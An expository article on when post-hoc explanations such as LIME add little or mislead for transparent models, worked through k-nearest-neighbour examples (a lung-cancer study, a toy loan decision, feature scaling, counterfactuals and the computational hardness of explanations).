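# When post-hoc explanations such as LIME are unnecessary or misleading

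## Transparent models and explanations added afterwards

Explainable artificial intelligence is the area of machine learning research that studies why models give the outputs they do. People can see this directly in some models, such as a short decision tree or a sum of a few weighted numbers. For larger models, researchers have developed procedures that probe the trained model from outside and produce an account of its predictions. Two widely used procedures are LIME, which fits a small linear formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of an input, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the parts of the input using a rule from cooperative game theory. Both work on any type of model, so people can also use them on models simple enough to understand without them.

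Pathan, Shorna and colleagues (2024) did this with a k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier in *The efficacy of machine learning models in lung cancer risk prediction*. A k-NN classifier keeps its labelled training examples and gives a new case the majority label among the k closest ones. The training data were 700 rows, each with 21 scores for things such as smoking, obesity and fatigue, and a label of low, medium or high lung-cancer risk. An automatic search over settings chose Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two rows on each score, and k = 3, so the labels of three of the 700 rows determine each prediction.

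The researchers used LIME to explain one "high" prediction from their k-NN model. They read the resulting bar chart as showing that the model predicted "high" because fatigue was above 5, passive smoking above 5, obesity between 4 and 7, and alcohol use above 7, among other conditions. But a k-NN model has no cut-off at a fatigue score of 5, because it only adds up differences between rows. The cut-offs for fatigue, obesity and alcohol match quartiles in the article's own table of the data, so they probably came from how LIME groups values and not from the classifier. The software had to find the three nearest rows to make the prediction, but the researchers never list them, even though they explained their decision tree by printing it.

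They wanted the chart to help patients and other non-technical people trust the result, and a bar chart may well look friendlier than three rows of 21 scores. But the case raises the general question of what an explanation added afterwards contributes, and whether it can do harm, when a person can already read how the model reached its prediction.

### The basic terms

Suppose a city's taxi tariff is 3 euros to start and 2 euros per kilometre. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a *model* as a fixed function that turns an input into a prediction, given some parameters. The tariff is a model in this sense, and its parameters are the 3 and the 2. A *feature* is any property of the input that enters the calculation, and the tariff has only one, distance. Its *prediction* for a ride of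 10 kilometres is 23 euros. In machine learning the parameters come from training on past examples, but Gambhir and colleagues consider size the only real difference between a machine-learned model and a traditional formula.

The tariff is a *transparent model* because a passenger can recompute the fare from its parts and see where each euro came from. A ride-hailing app that sets its prices from traffic, weather, demand and two hundred other signals is a *black box*. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret, and both are probably true of the app's model.

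Suppose the app quotes 31 euros on a wet evening and has a button marked "Why this price?". If the answer comes from a separate procedure applied to the pricing model after its training, it is a *post-hoc explanation*. If it concerns this ride rather than the company's pricing in general, it is a *local explanation*. An answer such as "base fare 3, distance +14, rain +6, rush hour +8" is a *feature attribution*, a list of numbers for how much each feature counted towards the prediction. A passenger who writes down fifty quotes and works out that the app charges about 4 euros plus 2 per kilometre, more after dark, has built a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates another model's outputs. LIME's bar chart for the lung-cancer classifier was a post-hoc, local feature attribution that LIME derived from a surrogate model.

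Researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" differently. Gambhir and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for how well a person understands a model's structure, and "explainability" for connecting that structure to existing knowledge in a scientific field. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the two terms interchangeably in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a model is "explainable" unless it comes with a definition.

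### Faithfulness, fidelity and plausibility

The passenger with the notebook may predict fares to within a euro and still be wrong about why they rise. Perhaps the app ignores the time and charges more when drivers are scarce, which happens to be at night. The passenger's rule then has high *fidelity*, meaning that its outputs match the model's on a stated set of inputs. But it lacks *faithfulness*, which is how closely an explanation matches the way the model reaches its prediction.

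Rudin describes the same problem in a case with much higher stakes. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule that flags people because they are black. That rule would misdescribe the computation and confuse a judge or a defendant. Rudin makes this criticism of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool for parole and bail decisions in the United States. ProPublica's model depended on race, and the journalists concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Whether or not that is so, agreement between two models' outputs does not establish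 that they use the same features.

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented case to distinguish it from faithfulness. An explanation system highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better at their task, because a sensible-looking highlight goes with a correct answer. The explanations are useful, and plausible when the model is right, but they are never faithful, because the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Good results in a user study therefore cannot prove that an explanation is faithful.

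Whether that is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) argues that the owner of a service robot may be well served by an explanation that merely fits the robot's behaviour, whereas an accident investigator needs the real reason. It adds that the person who receives the explanation may be unable to tell which kind it is. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who takes an explanation of a reoffending prediction to be the model's own reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least put the judge on guard. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes how such explanations might arise without any intent to deceive, when people tune a method until its output pleases its audience and end up with "misleading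 but plausible explanations".

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares ways of training a model under constraints on its explanations, using tasks with planted shortcuts, which are features that give the right answer for a bad reason. It evaluates the results with six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. The training objectives that most improved the plausibility of explanations were not the ones that most reduced reliance on the shortcuts, and a more plausible explanation did not imply less reliance on them.

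Measuring faithfulness is harder than defining it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. An invented example makes it easy to see how. A classifier gives the review "good, not awful" a probability of 0.9 of being positive. One explanation names the word "good" as decisive, and a rival names "not". The measure known as sufficiency keeps only the named word and counts a small fall in probability in the explanation's favour. Comprehensiveness deletes the named word and counts a large fall in its favour. Suppose the classifier returns these probabilities:

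| Word named | Probability with only that word | Probability without that word | Fall for sufficiency (small is better) | Fall for comprehensiveness (large is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

"Good" scores higher on sufficiency, while "not" scores higher on comprehensiveness. The choice of measure can matter in practice, because American law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for turning down an applicant, and Shanklin and colleagues hold that those reasons must be faithful.

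Jacovi and Goldberg go further and reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, arguing that people who understood the model would not need the explanation. With a transparent model, however, readers can check the explanation against the computation itself. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made this kind of check in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, when they tested it on small decision trees and logistic regressions whose important features they already knew. Running LIME on a transparent model therefore makes sense when the purpose is to test LIME.

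### Unnecessary or misleading

People tend to confuse two complaints about added explanations. An explanation is *unnecessary* when it repeats what a person can read in the model, and *misleading* when it contradicts it. Explaining the 23-euro taxi fare as 3 for the start and 20 for the distance is correct but unnecessary, because those amounts are already on the tariff card. Explaining it as 18 for the distance and 5 for the late hour is misleading, because it is false and contradicts the card.

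Showing that an explanation is unnecessary takes different evidence from showing that it is misleading. If LIME recovers the weights of a linear model, its explanation is redundant, but this doesn't show that it is harmful. A single wrong chart does show harm in that instance, even if charts are useful in general. A redundant explanation still takes time and has to be maintained, and Rudin objects that adding an explanation model to a black box leaves two models to troubleshoot. A misleading explanation can lead a developer to repair a feature that had nothing to do with the error.

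A table in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a long survey of the field, marks post-hoc analysis as "Not needed" for linear and logistic regression, decision trees, k-NN, rule lists, additive models and Bayesian models. The table does not address whether such analysis is misleading, and for k-NN even the claim that it is unnecessary is less simple than it looks. k-NN is considered readable because the neighbours show which past cases decided the current one. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (2025), for example, credits it with interpretable predictions because it relies on similar cases. LIME's bar chart shows which features mattered. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025), Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues call these the data perspective and the feature perspective, and they consider the usual description of k-NN as "self-interpretable"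 too simple. A defender of the lung-cancer chart can therefore fairly object that three rows do not by themselves rank 21 features.

The objection shows that the chart is more than repetition, but the chart can still be wrong. If all 700 training rows had the same fatigue score, fatigue would add the same amount to every distance and could not change which rows are nearest. A chart with a long bar for fatigue would then be wrong, and anyone with the training rows could show this.

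### How much a person can follow

All this assumes that somebody really can read the model, and the name of the model type does not guarantee it. Lipton separates three things that people mean by transparency. *Simulatability* concerns the whole model: a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Decomposability* concerns the parts: each input, parameter and calculation makes sense taken singly, as when a node in a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For a linear model one can prove that training arrives at a unique solution, and for deep neural networks, Lipton wrote in 2016, there was no such guarantee. (Usage has drifted here. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* the last term means that a user can follow the process from input to output.)

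A model can have one of these properties and lack another. The training of a linear model with thousands of heavily engineered features is well understood, but nobody can hold the model in mind or say what its inputs stand for. Parts that are easy to read can also be misleading. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

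How transparent the lung-cancer classifier is depends on which calculation one means. Training it only involves storing the rows, and its scores have ordinary names. But fully simulating one prediction takes 700 distances of 21 differences each, or 14,700 subtractions, which is more practical in a spreadsheet than by hand. Checking only the distances to the three rows it selected takes 63 subtractions, but doesn't establish that no other row was closer. Lipton notes a similar difference in decision trees, where the number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of the path from root to leaf. A full tree with 1,023 yes-or-no questions uses only ten of them for any one case.

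Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or trees are intrinsically interpretable; a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Trees have to be small to be readable, so *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still sorts models by Lipton's senses, caps the depth of its decision trees. In the extreme case, Sheh and Monteath count a printout of a computer's memory after every instruction as a true account of the decision, but such a printout is useless for anything but a trivial problem.

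Whether a model is understandable depends as much on the reader as on the model's size. Ribeiro and colleagues note that machine learning practitioners may be able to interpret a small Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that depend on one another, while lay people would prefer a handful of weighted features. Three rows of 21 scores may satisfy the analyst who prepared the data but mean nothing to the patient, so somebody still has to put the result into a form the patient can use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* acknowledges, despite its "Not needed" entries, that even linear and logistic regression may need visual aids for non-experts.

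## Reading a nearest-neighbour prediction from its neighbours

A single prediction by the lung-cancer classifier takes too many subtractions to follow on a page. A k-NN classifier with four training records and two features works the same way, and a reader can check every step by hand.

### The procedure

A k-NN classifier measures the distance from a new case, the *query*, to every stored record. It then has to "sort the distances, take the top k, count the labels", according to the Boston University lecture notes *k-Nearest Neighbors, Curse of Dimensionality, and Naive Bayes*.

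The most common choice is Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line between two points. Its square is easier to work with. For a query x and a record u with p features, it is

d²(x, u) = (x₁ − u₁)² + (x₂ − u₂)² + … + (xₚ − uₚ)²

Squaring the distances does not change their order, so the nearest records stay the same.

Whoever builds the model has to choose k, the distance and the weight of each vote. The documentation for *KNeighborsClassifier* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python tool, gives the defaults as five neighbours, Euclidean distance and equal votes. Carnegie Mellon University's *k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022) treats the vote as an average of labels coded 0 and 1, with a cutoff of 0.5. A larger k averages out labels that are wrong by chance but also brings in records that are less like the query, so practitioners usually try several values on data held back from training.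 With two labels, an odd k also prevents tied votes, which scikit-learn would otherwise silently settle in favour of the label with the smaller number.

### Four past applications

Suppose a lender uses k-NN with k = 3 to decide on loans. Feature 1 is monthly income and feature 2 is savings, both in thousands of euros above or below the average customer. The applicant is exactly average on both, so the query is (0, 0). The lender has four past applications on file:

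| Record | Feature 1 (income) | Feature 2 (savings) | Label | Squared distance (income + savings) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | approved | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | −2 | refused | 0 + 4 = 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | approved | 4 + 1 = 5 | 3 |
| D | 0 | −3 | refused | 0 + 9 = 9 | 4 |

A, B and C are the three nearest, and they vote two to one for approval.

A complete reading of the loan prediction gives the applicant records A, B and C with their labels and distances, the scale of each feature, and D, the next-nearest record, which missed the vote. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, considers the prediction of a similar, hypothetical image classifier "fully explained" once somebody shows the k similar images. For the loan, that would mean showing only A, B and C with their labels. These account for the vote, but the applicant could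 not check that they really were the nearest records or see how D was placed. The additional information is easy to obtain. One command in scikit-learn returns the neighbours with their distances, and requesting k + 1 neighbours adds D.

### Splitting the distance by feature

A squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per feature, so anyone can see where it comes from. A differs from the applicant only in income, and B and D only in savings. C differs in both, and income accounts for 4 of its 5 units. (The plain distance doesn't split this way: C is √5, or about 2.24, from the applicant, not 2 + 1.)

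In a picture borrowed from Barceló and colleagues, a circle grows around the applicant until it contains two records with the same label, which is a majority of three. It reaches A, then B, then C, which is the second approval. Had it reached D before C, the applicant would have been refused. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, by Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), proves the general rule that, with two labels and an odd k, the prediction depends only on which label's (k + 1)/2-th nearest record is closer. Here the deciding distances are those to the second-nearest record of each label, C at 5 and D at 9.

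C is therefore closer by 4, and this difference splits by feature too. On savings, D is 9 away and C is 1 away, which contributes 8 towards approval. On income, C is 4 away and D is 0 away, which contributes 4 against. The applicant got the loan because of savings, despite income. This feature attribution comes from the classifier's own arithmetic and needs no surrogate model.

It is not the only possible one, though. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, propose averaging over several records. For each feature they take the average distance to the nearest few records with the other label and subtract the average distance to the nearest few with the predicted label. Applied to the loan with squared differences, this gives:

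| Records compared | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| A with B (the nearest of each label) | −1 | +4 |
| A and C with B and D (averages) | −2.5 | +6 |
| C with D (the pair that decides the vote) | −4 | +8 |

The signs agree, but income counts for a quarter as much as savings in the first row and half as much in the last. All three rows use the same correct distances, so a lender who reports such a split should say which records the split compares.

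Vascotto and colleagues also tested how stable their split is by comparing the split for a case with those for slightly altered copies that got the same prediction. On five datasets, the feature rankings had average correlations between 0.52 and 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order every time. They consider this too variable and want a better method. They suspect that the nearest records with the other label partly cause the variation, because these records can be far from the case.

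Bley and colleagues had more success with a smoothed version of the C-and-D comparison. They tested each explanation by removing features in the order it ranked them and recording how soon the label changed. On nine of eleven datasets, their method did better than both SHAP and a simpler method that removes one feature at a time. They gave SHAP only ten random orders of removal per case. More orders might have narrowed the gap, but their own method needed only about as much computation as two ordinary predictions.

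### How close the call was

The vote was two to one, which software may report as a probability of 67 per cent. That number is a poor measure of how close the decision was, because it stays at 67 per cent until the decision changes. It also depends on how votes are weighted. If they were weighted by inverse distance, another option in scikit-learn, the same three records would give 74 per cent.

A better measure is how far the applicant's figures would have to move before the label changed. An altered input that receives a different prediction is a *counterfactual*. B already votes for refusal, so a second refusal has to come from D, and D has to push out an approved record. C is the easier one to push out. If the applicant has income x and savings y, D is closer than C when

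x² + (y + 3)² < (x − 2)² + (y − 1)²

The terms x² and y² cancel, and what remains simplifies to

x + 2y < −1

So the boundary between approval and refusal near this applicant is a straight line. If only savings change, y must fall just below −0.5 for a refusal, or a little over 500 euros less in the bank. If only income changes, x must fall just below −1, or a little over 1,000 euros less a month. The closest point on the line is (−0.2, −0.4), at a distance of 1/√5, or about 0.447. An applicant slightly more than 200 euros below average in income and 400 in savings would be refused. More income or more savings could never cause a refusal, because D would remain the farthest of the four records.

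"Closest" here means closest in straight-line distance. The combined change adds up to 600 euros, while changing savings alone takes only 500, so an applicant may well find the savings change more useful to know. The simple algebra also depends on using Euclidean distance and having so few records. With other distances or many neighbours, the search can become much harder.

A quicker check is to find the closest record with the other label. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, lists a 1995 paper by Dasarathy that offers this "nearest unlike neighbour" as an aid to estimating confidence. For the loan, this neighbour is B, at a distance of 2. That is more than four times the distance to the boundary, so anyone who relied on B alone would think the approval much safer than it was.

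The first record outside the vote is not always the important one. D matters because the vote was close and D has the losing label. If D had been an approval, the lender would have had to look further down the list for the next refusal. After a three-to-nil vote, two refusals would have to enter before the prediction changed. Under the rule from Bley and colleagues, the lender can stop at the (k + 1)/2-th nearest record with the losing label.

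### Scaling can reverse the decision

Now suppose the lender records income per quarter instead of per month. Every value of feature 1 triples, although nobody's income has changed. A moves to (3, 0) and C to (6, 1), while B and D stay put. The squared distances are now 9 for A, 4 for B, 37 for C and 9 for D. The three nearest neighbours are B, A and D, so the applicant gets a refusal.

If the lender multiplies income by s, C's squared distance is 4s² + 1. This exceeds D's squared distance of 9 when s is greater than √2 (about 1.41), so a factor smaller than three is enough to make D closer than C.

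The usual remedy is to put all features on a common scale before computing distances. *Standardisation* subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. *Min–max scaling* stretches or shrinks each feature so that its values in the training data run from 0 to 1. Either one makes the choice between months and quarters irrelevant. But both of them, computed from the four records, turn the original approval into a refusal:

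| Scaling | A | B | C | D | Three nearest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, monthly income | 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 | A, B, C | approved |
| None, quarterly income | 9 | 4 | 37 | 9 | B, A, D | refused |
| Standardised | 1.45 | 1.60 | 6.22 | 3.60 | A, B, D | refused |
| Min–max | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.56 | A, B, D | refused |

This happens because savings vary more than income in these records, so dividing by the spread shrinks differences in savings more and brings D closer relative to C. A lender with thousands of records would get more stable scales, but would still have to choose how to scale the data. Scaling sets how many euros of savings count as much as one euro of monthly income: 1 without scaling, 3 with quarterly income, and about 1.9 with standardisation. Choosing among these values means judging which customers resemble each other, which arithmetic alone can't settle.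 An explanation that leaves out the scaling therefore omits a judgement that determined the prediction.

Real data can show the same effect. scikit-learn's *Importance of Feature Scaling* trains k-NN on two measurements of wine: proline, which runs to about 1,000, and hue, which stays below 10. Without scaling, proline determines nearly all of the distance. Scaling lets hue count too, producing what the page calls "completely different models". The page recommends scaling when all features are likely to help prediction, but warns that it can make the model worse when the features with small values are mostly noise, because it gives that noise more weight.

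The type of distance also matters. Under Manhattan distance, which the lung-cancer study used, C and D are both 3 from the applicant (2 + 1 and 0 + 3), so they tie for third place, but they have different labels. Barceló and colleagues settle such ties in favour of the positive label, here approval. In scikit-learn the result depends on the order of the training data, so the applicant might get the loan because C comes before D.

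### A reading from real data

Politecnico di Torino's *Lab 1 — Interpretable by Design Models* has students read k-NN predictions of diabetes. The classifier stores eight min–max-scaled features for each of 76,902 patients and bases each prediction on the six nearest (k = 6). For one patient, the printout lists six neighbours, all with diabetes, and gives each one's distance, blood glucose, body mass index (BMI) and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar.

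The first neighbour is at distance 0. It is the patient's own record, because the exercise takes its queries from the training data. One of the six votes is therefore the patient's own diagnosis, which would not be available for a new patient. (scikit-learn leaves a record out of its own neighbours if the user asks about the stored data as a whole, but not if the user passes the record in as a query.)

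The nearest other patient is at distance 0.0497. The differences in blood glucose and BMI are 0.0227 and 0.0442, and their squares add up to the whole squared distance, with BMI contributing about four-fifths. Differences in blood glucose and BMI also account for the whole distance to each of the other four neighbours. All six records must therefore agree on HbA1c and on the five features that the printout omits: age group, sex, smoking history, high blood pressure and heart disease.

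Scaling helps explain this. Sex is coded as 0 or 1, so a difference in sex adds as much to the distance as the gap between the lowest and highest BMI in the training data. With so many patients on file, the nearest ones will often match exactly on every yes-or-no feature. These matches follow from how the exercise codes the data, and may or may not make medical sense. A reader who saw only six similar patients might take the similarity for a finding about diabetes.

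The printout stops at the sixth neighbour, so it can omit others that are equally close. For a second patient, the last four neighbours listed are all at distance 0.0073, and others at that distance may have missed the vote only because of their place in the file. Swapping one of them in would not change the prediction if the vote were six to nil, but it could turn a four–two vote into a three–three tie. Scikit-learn would then predict "no diabetes", because that label has the smaller number.

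### Causes and wrong labels

The lender can now tell the applicant why the answer was yes, which records decided it and how little would have changed it. But this doesn't show that savings make people repay their loans. Suppose the lender adds shoe size as a third feature. A, B and D wear the applicant's size, and C's is 2.1 sizes larger. C's squared distance rises from 5 to 9.41, D replaces C among the nearest neighbours, and the answer changes to no. It would be accurate to say that shoe size decided the case, because the classifier used it. But reading the model as a description of borrowers too would require assuming that its structure reflects the world, and *Methods Overview* points out that statisticians need many assumptions to justify that step.

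Similarly, the neighbours show which labels the classifier used, but not whether those labels were correct. If C's approval was a clerical error, correcting it turns the vote into two to one for refusal. If B's refusal was the error instead, correcting it makes the approval unanimous. Correcting a label doesn't change the distances, so they can't reveal the mistake.

Even correct labels can mislead, because people with identical features can have different outcomes. Suppose 10 per cent of applicants with exactly these figures would fail to repay. The best possible rule approves them all and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A classifier with k = 1 copies the label of a single neighbour, so it is wrong whenever the neighbour and the applicant have different outcomes. Even with unlimited data, that happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, of cases. Carnegie Mellon University derives the general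 result that, with unlimited data, this classifier's error rate is at most twice that of the best rule.

Reading the neighbours can still help find such problems when the true outcomes of some other cases are known. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) recommends examining why the neighbours of misclassified cases have the wrong labels, since this often suggests a better distance or better features. The lender could collect approved loans that went unpaid and check which past customers had voted for them. If the same record kept turning up, the lender would have good reason to inspect that customer's file.

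## When the neighbours are too complex to read

To read the loan prediction in full, a person had to look at four records with two features each. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 features, one for each pixel. A k-NN classifier with k = 3 would return three neighbours containing 2,352 numbers in total, and splitting one distance by feature would produce 784 terms. In a paper revised in January 2026, Barceló and colleagues object that k-NN is only as interpretable as its individual records and features. With hundreds of features, a person may be unable to take in even one neighbour.

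Neighbours can still be useful when they are too complex to read. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* describes them as vital in fields such as healthcare, where users want strong evidence before they let software influence a decision. A doctor who gets three past patients with 800 measurements each can look up their files and check their diagnoses, but can't easily say which measurements made those patients similar to the new one. Barceló and colleagues therefore ask which features are enough to determine the prediction, and how small a change would reverse it.

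### Fixing a prediction and reversing it

A *sufficient reason* is a set of features whose values determine the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Barceló and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no features. We can picture these as a burglar alarm's two motion sensors (features 1 and 2) and main switch (feature 3). The alarm sounds if the switch is on and at least one sensor detects movement. The training data contain all eight possible inputs and k is 1, so the classifier returns the stored label.

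Suppose both sensors and the switch are off, so the input is (0, 0, 0) and the alarm is silent. One sufficient reason is {3}, because the alarm can't sound while the switch is off. Another is {1, 2}, because the alarm can't sound while both sensors are off. The set {1, 2} is *minimal*, meaning that no part of it is enough. For example, if only sensor 1 has to stay off, the input (0, 1, 1) still sounds the alarm. The set {3} is also *minimum*, meaning that no sufficient reason has fewer features. Every minimum sufficient reason is minimal, but {1, 2} shows that a minimal one may not be minimum.

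The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, and sometimes it is the only one. For the loan applicant with average income and savings, neither figure alone guarantees approval. With average savings, for example, a low enough income still leads to a refusal. The only sufficient reason is both figures together, so the applicant learns nothing new from it.

The closest counterfactuals for the silent alarm are (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Each makes two changes, setting the switch and one sensor to 1. In general, a counterfactual must change at least one feature in every sufficient reason, because any sufficient reason left intact would guarantee the original output.

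Barceló and colleagues also compute a counterfactual for an image. They trained a classifier with k = 1 on fours and nines from MNIST, with every pixel either black or white. It correctly labels one test image as a 4. The smallest change that makes the prediction a 9 flips 13 of the 784 pixels. Because flipping those 13 changes the prediction, every sufficient reason for the "4" must include at least one of them. They find that these pixels correspond to key differences in the shape of the digits.

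Digits are an easy case for both kinds of explanation, because anyone can see that one handwritten 4 resembles another and can view 13 pixels together as part of a picture. With 784 blood measurements, the neighbours would be much harder to compare by eye, so a list of 13 measurements would be a bigger improvement over them, provided somebody knew what each measurement meant. But the search looks for the smallest change that reverses the prediction, and unless somebody adds further conditions, it may combine values that never occur together and so describe a patient who could not exist.

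### What a computer can find in reasonable time

Finding these explanations can take far more computation than making the prediction. A problem is *tractable* if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the data. Nobody knows a method that fast for any *NP-hard* problem, and none exists unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. Barceló and colleagues proved the following results for classifiers with two labels. "Hard" means NP-hard or comparably difficult, and Hamming distance is the number of yes-or-no features on which two records differ.

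| Distance | k | Closest counterfactual | Checking a sufficient reason, or finding a minimal one | Finding a minimum sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | any fixed odd number | tractable | tractable | hard |
| Manhattan | 1 | hard | tractable | hard |
| Manhattan | 3 or more | hard | hard | hard |
| Hamming | 1 | hard | tractable | hard |
| Hamming | 3 or more | hard | hard | hard |

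Euclidean distance is easier because the squared terms cancel, as they did in the loan example. The boundary between "closer to C" and "closer to D" was a straight line there, and with more features it is a flat surface. The inputs that receive a given prediction therefore form a collection of regions with flat sides. Standard methods can quickly find the nearest point in such a region, which gives a counterfactual. They can also test whether the region contains any point with certain features held fixed, which checks a sufficient reason.

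Under Manhattan distance, the terms do not cancel and the boundary bends. The proof of hardness needs only two records, one with each label, and k = 1. To reverse the prediction, the input has to become closer to the record with the other label. Changing a feature helps only while its value is crossing the gap between the two records' values. Each feature is therefore close to an all-or-nothing choice, with a fixed amount of change needed to reach the far side and a fixed gain for crossing. Choosing which features to change within a limited total is then like choosing which items to pack in a bag with a weight limit, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. The difficulty comes from the number of features rather than the amount of data, since two records are enough to produce it.

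To find a minimal sufficient reason, a program can start with all the features and try dropping each one in turn, leaving it out if the rest are still enough. For the alarm, this gives {1, 2} if the program tries to drop the switch first, and {3} if it tries a sensor first. The result doesn't show whether another order would have led to a smaller set, which is why finding a minimum sufficient reason is so much harder. This problem is also hard for models other than k-NN, and according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), it is NP-hard even for decision trees.

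The program also needs to check whether a set of features is sufficient. With k = 1 and Manhattan or Hamming distance, it can keep the chosen features fixed, copy all the others from each record with the other label in turn, and see whether the prediction changes. If it never does, the set is sufficient. This shortcut fails with k = 3 because two records with the other label have to be close at the same time, and copying one may move the input away from the other.

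Even for Euclidean distance, the search is tractable only when k is small, because the number of regions to search grows steeply with k. With 500 records of each label and k = 1, there are at most 500 regions for each prediction. With k = 5, the method considers every combination of three records with one label and two with the other, about 2.6 trillion in total. Barceló and colleagues show that, under assumptions most specialists accept, no method for finding counterfactuals can avoid this kind of growth.

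The lung-cancer classifier uses Manhattan distance and k = 3, which puts it in a row of the table where every problem is computationally hard. Hardness describes how running time grows in the worst case, so a computer may still be able to handle the classifier's 21 features. The classifier also has three labels, and merging two of them to get a two-label problem works only for k = 1.

### Experiments with one neighbour

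Barceló and colleagues tested their methods on a 2020 MacBook Pro, always with k = 1. They used MNIST images at several resolutions, labelling each image by whether it showed a chosen digit. They also generated random strings of yes-or-no features and randomly gave each string one of two labels with equal probability.

Each combination of explanation and distance needed its own software. For Euclidean counterfactuals, the experiments used a standard package for convex optimisation, the type of problem that the flat-sided regions produce. For minimal sufficient reasons under Manhattan distance, they used the copying check, which needed a library for fast neighbour search to run quickly. For Manhattan counterfactuals, they used another team's program.

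Two approaches to finding counterfactuals under Hamming distance were compared on the random data, with 30 runs per setting. One used Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, to minimise the number of changes directly. The other used a SAT solver, a program that looks for yes-or-no values satisfying a list of logical conditions. Gurobi scaled much better with the size of the data, although it had eight processor threads and the SAT solver only one. The SAT approach also needs a condition for every pair of records with opposite labels, which makes 250,000 conditions for 1,000 records split evenly between the two labels.

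Barceló and colleagues report in their introduction that even the hard problems took under two minutes with hundreds of features and thousands of records. Their discussion of the experiments is more cautious and mentions only up to a thousand records. Either way, NP-hardness did not rule out explanations for datasets of a useful size. Two minutes is a reasonable wait for a customer who appeals against a decision, but far too long for a service that explains every prediction in real time. The results also don't show how the methods would perform with k = 3 or k = 5, common choices for which the theory predicts much more work.

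### An attribution from average distances

Vascotto and colleagues offer a rule that takes much less computation. For each feature, it compares the average distances to the two labels. A positive result means that the feature brings the case closer to the predicted label. The rule then rescales the results so that their squares add up to 1.

For the original loan applicant, with two records per label and plain differences, the rule gives −1.5 for income and +2 for savings, or −0.6 and +0.8 after rescaling. The signs are right, but rescaling hides how close the decision was, because it makes the overall size of the numbers the same for a narrow approval as for a comfortable one.

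An applicant near the boundary is a harder test. Suppose somebody has an average income and savings 600 euros below average. D is now closer than C, so A, B and D vote, and the classifier refuses the applicant. The table uses squared differences because they add up to the quantities the classifier compares. Positive numbers count towards refusal.

| Records compared | Income | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
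| A with B (one record per label) | +1.0 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| A and C with B and D (two per label) | +2.5 | −2.4 | +0.1 |
| C with D (the pair that decides the vote) | +4.0 | −3.2 | +0.8 |

With one record per label, the rule gives more evidence against the refusal than for it, although the applicant was refused. It also ranks savings above income, while the deciding pair, C and D, puts income first. With two records per label, the total has the right sign for this applicant, but only just. For an applicant whose savings are 550 euros below average, who is also refused, the total is −0.2, which has the wrong sign. Comparing C with D always gives the right sign, because that comparison settles the vote.

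The rule goes wrong because it averages over records whose exact distances did not matter. A was well inside the circle of three neighbours for either applicant, so moving it somewhat nearer or farther would have changed nothing. Vascotto and colleagues let the user choose the number of records separately from k, so the averages can also include records that had no vote. This is sensible because when all k neighbours have the same label, only records beyond them can provide a contrast with the case.

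They also tested whether stable explanations could pick out the cases on which k-NN, a neural network and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) all agreed. A score of 0.5 is chance level. The k-NN explanations scored between 0.41 and 0.84 on five datasets, and below 0.5 on two of them. The neural network's explanations scored only 0.05 on one dataset. This test is weak evidence about faithfulness, because three models can agree on a case even if one model's explanation of it is bad.

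### Distances that a neural network learned

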